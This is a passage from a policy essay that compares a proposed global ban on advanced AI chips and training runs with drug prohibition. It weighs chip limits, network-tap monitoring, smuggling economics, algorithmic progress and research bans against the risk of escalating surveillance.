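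| Persistence | mixed: most licensing ended, but the emergency powers behind it lasted until 2018 | mixed: the 2022 controls remain, while several later ones lapsed |

Together, the encryption and chip records undermine the idea that controls on computing can only grow. The chip record still fits the critics' second premise fairly well. Officials justified the rules of 2023, 2025 and November 2026 partly by pointing to ways around the previous ones. The new monitoring has mainly affected chip companies, data centres and their business customers. No American has had their home searched for owning a graphics card, because owning one is legal.

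Export controls on encryption and AI chips are an uncertain guide to a global ban, mainly because they stop sales to foreigners and so create few of the domestic offences that led police to use informants, raids and wiretaps against drugs. A global ban would create such offences. It would also need China's cooperation, whereas the current rules have given China reasons to evade them and to develop its own chips. Both records also come from the United States, whose courts and companies were unusually able to resist.

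The chip controls are also only four years old. Most of the escalation in American drug law came more than four years after the Harrison Act.

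## Arguments from analogy: would a ban on advanced computing escalate the same way?

Whether a ban on advanced computing would escalate as drug prohibition did depends largely on what its enforcers would have to monitor. Inspectors could monitor chip factories and large data centres without disturbing many people, but they would disturb far more if they also had to look for small groups of chips in private buildings or forbidden ideas in scientific papers. People who have debated such a ban disagree about how soon, if ever, these wider searches would be needed.

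### The main positions

Barnett (2023) argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that governments could plausibly sustain a ban for more than a few decades only by building a "global police state", though he called this conclusion uncertain. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so a ban that made hardware about ten times more expensive might lose its effect within a decade. Better algorithms would also reduce the computing a developer needs. He thought human-level AI might eventually take only 10²⁴ operations to train, an amount of computing that cost about $1 million in 2023. Governments would then have to stop researchers from sharing methods, and so police "what is ordinarily considered free speech".

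Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who took part in the same 2023 debate, expected illegal laboratories to rent hardware in countries outside the ban. She thought enforcement would get harder every year as chips became cheaper and smaller, and that countries inside the ban would be tempted to attack those outside it before the outsiders' research got too far ahead.

Barnett's argument about hardware is weaker than his argument about algorithms. Chips get cheaper because a few companies keep improving them, and a worldwide ban would control those companies. If they stopped improving chips, prices would fall much more slowly. Progress in algorithms would be harder to stop because it doesn't depend on factories that inspectors could close.

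His historical examples also support only part of his case. Governments turned a 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests into a treaty in 1963, and many have banned human cloning with no end date. Germany suspended nuclear power for three months in 2011 and later phased it out completely. These bans lasted, but none needed a police state, because few people wanted to do what was banned and even fewer could do it in secret.

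The best-known reply is *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published in July 2026 by the blogger Scott Alexander, who had worked on Plan A. He separates the direct harm of a rule, such as more expensive chips, from the indirect harm of enforcing it, such as drug raids. He expects Plan A to raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent, while the price of computing falls by about 30 per cent a year. He thinks it would move chipmaking from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance, and that most people outside the industry wouldn't notice, as with licensed medicines. He adds that the United States imposed identity and security checks on chip buyers in January 2026, and that the people who call Plan A a dystopia don't seem to have objected.

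Alexander's comparison holds as long as dangerous training needs chips that only a few factories can make, in numbers that only a data centre can house. Barnett is worried about what happens once those conditions no longer hold, so to some extent they are describing different stages of the same ban.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, would extend the ban to private owners from the start. The website for If Anyone Builds It, a book on the danger by MIRI leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains the policy in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. Individuals could own no more than about eight unmonitored Nvidia H100s, and AI research would be illegal. A limit set too high, on this view, "means everyone dies", whereas one set too low would hamper a few people,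 since nine H100s cost at least $270,000.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents a similar policy as a draft agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap training runs, track AI chips and check how their owners use them. It would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect, but people could still use today's AI.

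### Chips in private hands

A limit of eight H100s would affect few people at home, because hardly anyone owns $320,000 of data-centre chips. It would affect more people if the law counted gaming hardware. In October 2023, American export rules covered one gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090. By those rules' measure of computing power, three of these cards equal one H100, so a gaming café with 25 of them would exceed the limit. The cards have much less memory and slower connections than H100s and would train a large model badly. A legislature might still count them to keep the rule simple, or it might exempt them and create a loophole.

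Plan A would regulate ordinary devices through their manufacturers. Alexander writes that, at current growth rates, consumer hardware would reach the threshold for the plan's limits in the mid-2030s. Tradable limits on output would then act like a tax on buyers, except on chips redesigned so they could not train AI. Nobody would need a licence to own a laptop, and police would have no reason to search for one. The most similar drug rules are the American controls on methamphetamine ingredients, which worked when they targeted large suppliers.

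The estimate that consumer devices pose little danger depends on how well developers can train a model across scattered machines. A critic replying to the essay *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State* points out that researchers are working on training over the internet. If they succeed, monitoring only specialized chips will no longer be enough, and the critic expects monitoring proposals to "simply become more invasive". Drug law expanded similarly when chemists found substitutes for listed drugs.

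### Could the monitoring outlive the privacy rules?

Plan A's inspectors would rely partly on network taps, devices that copy the data entering or leaving a data centre, to check what its computers are doing. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the centre's price, and taps on its internal traffic between 0.2 and 1.5 per cent. The low cost makes verification practical but also removes a restraint on surveillance. An American wiretap costs about $93,000 on average, which gives police a reason to choose their targets.

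*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of Plan A, warns that the taps would make it technically trivial for governments to read almost anything people do with AI. The plan would also end the training of new open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines, so anyone who wanted an advanced model would have to use a monitored data centre. Plan A's main safeguard is zero data retention, under which AI companies don't store what users type. According to the critique, the plan guarantees this for at most 100,000 H100s' worth of computing worldwide. Another 100 million would have a weaker, probabilistic form, and up to 100 billion would have none.

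If all three limits were full, about a millionth of the world's AI computing would have complete protection and about a thousandth would have the weaker kind. The share of conversations protected would probably be larger, since a chat with a modest model uses far less computing than automated research. The critique's main objection is that governments could drop the privacy rules and keep the taps. Plan A has elaborate penalties for a country that abandons the deal but nothing comparable for a country that spies on users, and the critic argues that it relies on hope instead.

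In the discussion below the critique, one of Plan A's authors accepted that the United States and China might begin with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but said the same was true of the alternatives. He added that the plan would still work without the ban on open-weight models and with zero retention for a much larger share of computing. He also said it would leave advanced AI with more companies in more countries, which makes abuse by any one government harder.

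*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers an objection from Krier, a policy lead at Google DeepMind, that the plan's verification system would catch countries that broke the deal but would not prevent governments from abusing it. The paper argues that the American government can already look inside data centres when it wants to, take control of a company under the Defense Production Act, or block a model with export controls. It adds that the system's taps would let the public and foreign governments see what only Washington can see now.

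The June 2026 order against Anthropic supports the claim that the government already has substantial power. But as a reader of the critique pointed out, the government must currently demand conversations from a company and give a reason, whereas Plan A would give it direct access to the hardware. A company can refuse, delay or go to court. The history of drug enforcement also supports the critic, because the Drug Enforcement Administration collected phone records in bulk for two decades and other agencies used them in unrelated cases. Plan A may still be better than the alternatives, but that would not make its privacy rules more likely to survive.

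Some designs would be harder to abuse. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, distinguishes between kinds of "pause button" in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a survey of reactions by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Under Plan A, a government that shut down its rival's AI chips would expect to lose its own. That kind of switch would be much less useful for silencing a newspaper or an opposition party than one that could disable a single customer. Taps could also be designed to report only whether a computation matches its declaration, so a later government would have to replace the equipment before it could read people's messages.

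Foreign inspectors might also help, because each government would have a rival watching for changes to the equipment. But Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that countries would have to trust one another not to use inspections for spying. He also argues that monitoring can reveal a violation but doesn't give either side a reason to stay in the agreement as their relative power changes.

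Ramez Naam, a technology writer, objects to the whole approach, calling Plan A "a recipe for authoritarianism" that violates the spirit of constitutional protections for speech and privacy. Mowshowitz replies that the war on drugs, income-tax reporting and pandemic rules all intrude more than Plan A would, and that the United States is still a largely free country. His reply does little to reassure critics who cite drug prohibition, because they are warning about the damage it did to a country that remained free.

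### Drugs and AI chips compared

In the economic models, six variables affect how hard a ban is to enforce. The first two in the table clearly favor enforcement of a ban on AI chips, while the other four are mixed or uncertain.

| Variable | Illegal drugs | AI chips and training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | millions of farmers and many small laboratories | a handful of advanced chip factories |
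| Cost lost per seizure | about 2% of cocaine's retail price at export | probably a large share of the price |
| Detectability | a year's supply of fentanyl might fit in ten barrels | easy for 10,000 chips, hard for eight |
| Elasticity | about −0.5, possibly stronger in the long run | unknown, and probably very different for states and hobbyists |
| Substitutes | other drugs, some of them stronger | rented chips, gaming cards and better algorithms |
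| Enforcers' incentives | most American states let police keep much of what they seize | set by the law, but seized chips would be valuable |

How easy banned computing is to detect depends most on its scale. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw up to 7 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 6,000 American homes, and a power company would notice that. Eight draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric ovens. To find so few chips, police would have to rely on electricity bills, heat and informants, as they did to find indoor cannabis farms.

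Nobody has measured how much demand for banned training runs would fall as their price rose. A government that expected AI to decide a war would pay almost any price, while a start-up would give up once a run cost more than it could earn. If most of the remaining buyers were governments, a crackdown could raise smugglers' revenue, as it does with cocaine. But it would be less likely than a drug crackdown to cause street violence, because smugglers selling in bulk to a few governments would have no retail territory to fight over.

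Unlike drug dealers, AI companies can also lobby. In July 2026, while officials in Washington were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, Nvidia's chief executive publicized an open letter against it that Meta, Microsoft and others had signed. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) adds that the ban was also opposed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had given $26 million to a political group supporting President Trump. Firms with that much influence are more likely to weaken a ban than to suffer an excessive one, as American opioid companies showed when they lobbied Congress in 2016. If the ban put these firms out of business, this protection would disappear, and the remaining violators would be small, secretive and unpopular, much like the people who bore the worst of drug enforcement.

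### What a seized chip costs

Seizing a larger share of shipments adds far more to a smuggler's costs for chips than for cocaine. Suppose a smuggler pays $40,000 for each H100, the price Alexander gives. If the authorities seize 20 per cent of shipments, the smuggler must buy 1.25 chips for each one delivered, at a cost of $50,000. If they seize 40 per cent, the smuggler must buy 1.67 chips, at a cost of about $66,700, which is a third more. The same change in enforcement added $833 to the cost of a kilogram of cocaine, less than 1 per cent of its retail price.

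The two percentages have different bases because a smuggled chip also sells for more than the smuggler paid for it. If the illegal price were $80,000, the extra $16,700 would be 21 per cent of it, which is still a large increase for the smuggler's customers.

The bill for 10,000 chips would rise from $500 million to $667 million, which might ruin a start-up, but a determined government could afford it. The greater danger to a large smuggling operation is discovery. If the chips travel in 50 shipments and the authorities catch one shipment in 20, the chance that they catch at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. A cocaine trafficker can absorb the loss of a load, since customers want only a few grams each. But somebody assembling a single cluster has to bring all the chips together, so one captured shipment may lead investigators to the rest.

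This estimate treats the shipments as independent, so it would not hold if a corrupt official let all 50 through or a government smuggled chips for itself. Smugglers may have taken well over 100,000 chips to China in a single year despite American export controls. But owning those chips was legal in China, so the buyers had no need to hide their data centres from the police. Under a global ban, they would have to hide them unless their government was helping.

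### The falling threshold

The strongest case for escalation is that a limit on computing must keep falling to prevent the same result. If a capability takes *N* chips to train today, and algorithmic progress divides the requirement by a factor *g* each year, then the number of years until it fits on eight chips is:

years = ln(*N*/8) ÷ ln(*g*)

For a capability that needs 10,000 chips, the answer is 17.6 years if *g* is 1.5, 6.5 years if *g* is 3, and 4.0 years if *g* is 6. Starting with 100,000 chips adds only 2.1 years at *g* = 3, because the number of chips needed falls by two-thirds each year. The rate of progress therefore matters much more than the size of today's largest training runs.

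Estimates of *g* vary. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed standard had halved about every eight months (likely range five to fourteen). That puts *g* at about 2.8 (likely range 1.8 to 5.3). The study of image recognition that Barnett cites implies about 2.5. Epoch's later work, which compares models across many tests, gave somewhat higher figures, so 6 is a reasonable value for a fast case. Alexander's statement that AI prices fall by 98 per cent a year refers to the cost of running a model, which also depends on cheaper chips and competition between sellers, so it is not an estimate of *g*.

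Progress may be slower on small machines. In a 2025 study, Hans Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain in the efficiency of small models between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of about 1.5 a year. Most of the larger gains that others had measured came from methods that help more as compute grows, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If that pattern continues, a developer hiding eight chips would benefit much less from progress than a company with 100,000.

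The formula's simplifications could make its estimate too late or too early. It assumes that the run on eight chips takes no longer than the original. A developer who let it run ten times as long would be ready 2.1 years sooner at *g* = 3. But eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, and just storing a model with a trillion adjustable numbers takes about 2,000 gigabytes. Developers would have to get the same ability from a much smaller model, and nobody knows how small such a model can be. Eight H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed would also need about ten years to perform the 10²⁴ operations that Barnett thought might be enough.

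Plan A, which the AI Futures Project announced in *AI 2040*, is meant to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If a capability initially needs 10,000 chips, *g* would have to average no more than about 2.0 to keep it out of reach of eight chips for those ten years, and below about 1.3 to do so for thirty. Most estimates of recent progress are above both figures.

Violators could start before eight chips were enough. In a comment under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone who apparently helped write the plan estimates that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. Algorithmic progress would make up for that shortage in 3.1 years at *g* = 3, or 8.4 years at *g* = 1.5. The commenter thinks such a project would also struggle to stay hidden, or to use the best legal AI systems for its research without inspectors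 noticing. Even so, Plan A's prospects depend on slowing algorithmic progress as well as counting chips.

If research kept reducing the computing power needed to build a banned system, a government could lower the legal threshold and monitor more people, accept that the ban would stop working, or restrict the research itself. Drug prohibition has no real equivalent. Chemists do invent stronger drugs, but a kilogram of cocaine has the same effect as it did in 1961.

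### What a research ban would involve

A research ban could make a chip limit last much longer if it worked. Cutting *g* from 3 to 1.5 would extend the 10,000-chip limit from 6.5 years to 17.6. Governments could try this by restricting experiments, funding or the exchange of ideas, listed roughly from least to most harmful to liberty.

A compute cap by itself restricts experiments, because researchers usually have to test a new method at large scale to learn whether it works there. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant estimates that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Another favours a version of Plan A that would cap compute tightly and leave research alone, and thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Enforcing this version would not require controlling what anyone wrote or said.

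Restricting money would mean forbidding people to found AI laboratories, invest in them or pay researchers. Companies keep accounts, so regulators could enforce this against large firms without much new surveillance. These restrictions would end many people's careers, but governments have closed industries before.

Restrictions on ideas raise different problems. One participant in the same discussion would let researchers share advanced methods only with colleagues who had passed a security check, and would make wider disclosure a serious crime. He cites American secrecy rules on radar and nuclear weapons as evidence that such limits can last. Those rules mostly bind people who work on government projects, whereas AI researchers work in universities and companies worldwide, and many publish freely. The 1999 appeals-court ruling on encryption software, though later withdrawn, suggests that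 American judges might treat a licensing rule for publications as an unconstitutional prior restraint.

Of all the parts of a computing ban, enforcement against ideas would most resemble drug policing. Like a drug buyer and seller, two researchers who exchange a forbidden method have no reason to call the police, so investigators would need informants, undercover colleagues or access to private messages. The offence would also need a definition, which could be even harder to apply than the American law on drugs that resemble controlled ones. A jury might have to decide whether a paper on more efficient image recognition brought superintelligence closer.

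One of Plan A's authors told the advocate of secrecy that restricting speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, although he was open to stricter rules if there were the political will and a way to limit the harm. Plan A would do nearly the opposite and make companies publish their methods. Regulators would ban specific lines of research they considered dangerous, and outsiders could inspect the evidence. Companies would also have less reason to invent new methods if competitors could copy them at once. The authors consider this an advantage because nobody can withdraw an algorithm once it has been discovered.

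People working on secret projects can read published papers too, but secrecy could also undermine a treaty. If only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method, either could use it covertly on a few chips, and neither could be confident that the other wasn't doing so.

The case for a ban on ideas is weakest if Gundlach and colleagues are right, because a compute cap alone would then cause most of the slowdown. If they are wrong and small groups can make large advances on cheap computers, a ban on ideas would be far more valuable, but it would also be harder to enforce and more damaging to liberty, because police would have to find those groups.

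### Would a cap encourage low-compute methods?

Smugglers under pressure tend to switch to drugs with more doses per gram, and a cap on computing might similarly lead developers to look for methods that use fewer chips. If so, the ban would speed up the progress that makes it unenforceable. People often cite DeepSeek as an example, but it is a doubtful one because it apparently used restricted chips.

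The largest AI developers spend billions of dollars on computing, so they already have strong reasons to use less of it. A cap would add another, because a firm that could not buy more chips could grow only by getting more out of those it had. This would be legal, well-paid work at large companies, whereas the search for more potent drugs takes place in hidden laboratories. A cap that limited only the number of chips would in effect encourage legitimate firms to reduce the amount of computing everyone else needs to get the same results.

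Other effects would work against this. Researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, and investors would put less money into an industry that could not expand. If the law also capped what AI systems could do, an efficient method would save a firm money but not let it sell a more capable product. Total progress might therefore fall even as a larger share of it went into efficiency. There is too little evidence to say which effect would be larger, and a ban's designers would be unwise to assume that *g* would stay the same.

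### When a single violation could be a disaster

Governments tolerate much leakage in drug prohibition because the harm is spread over many small sales. If police stop nine-tenths of the heroin entering a city, they have prevented much of the damage, even though some users still die. People who expect a catastrophe from AI think one successful violation of a computing ban could be enough to cause it.

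If ten secret projects each have a 10 per cent chance of building a dangerous system, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. If tougher enforcement cuts each project's chance to 1 per cent, the combined chance is still nearly 10 per cent. A drug agency that reduced its problem by nine-tenths would consider that a success, but an AI agency with the same record could reasonably ask for more power.

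An official who accepts these stakes can justify almost any measure that lowers the risk. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Even Barnett would prefer a global police state to an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, though he thought the evidence fell far short of showing that. Drug enforcement escalated partly because it kept failing, but a computing ban could escalate even while it was working, because any remaining risk would seem too great.

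Even when the stakes are high, some harsh measures would achieve little. Raiding the homes of people with ten chips would do little good if the main danger came from a government with 10,000. The raids might even help that government by using up inspectors' time and turning voters against the ban. A small project that did train a capable system on eight chips could run only a few copies at first, which might give others time to respond. The case for harsh enforcement is much stronger against large projects, which inspectors can find without searching homes.

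The history of drug prohibition suggests that officials may ignore this distinction. The American government compared cocaine smugglers to an attacking army to justify killing boat crews, although each boat carried a tiny part of the country's supply. Officials enforcing a computing ban could make a similar claim about any violator, and many would believe it.

Buterin proposes that both sides agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as a severe pandemic or unemployment above 25 per cent. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the agreement, since AI developers have passed earlier warning signs with little pause. The same method could limit enforcement. A law passed in calm conditions could allow searches and force only against large clusters and require a new vote to extend them to small ones. Congress, by contrast, acted while the public was still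 alarmed when it passed the drug penalties of 1986, four months after a basketball player's death, and the secret-search power of 2001, six weeks after a terrorist attack.
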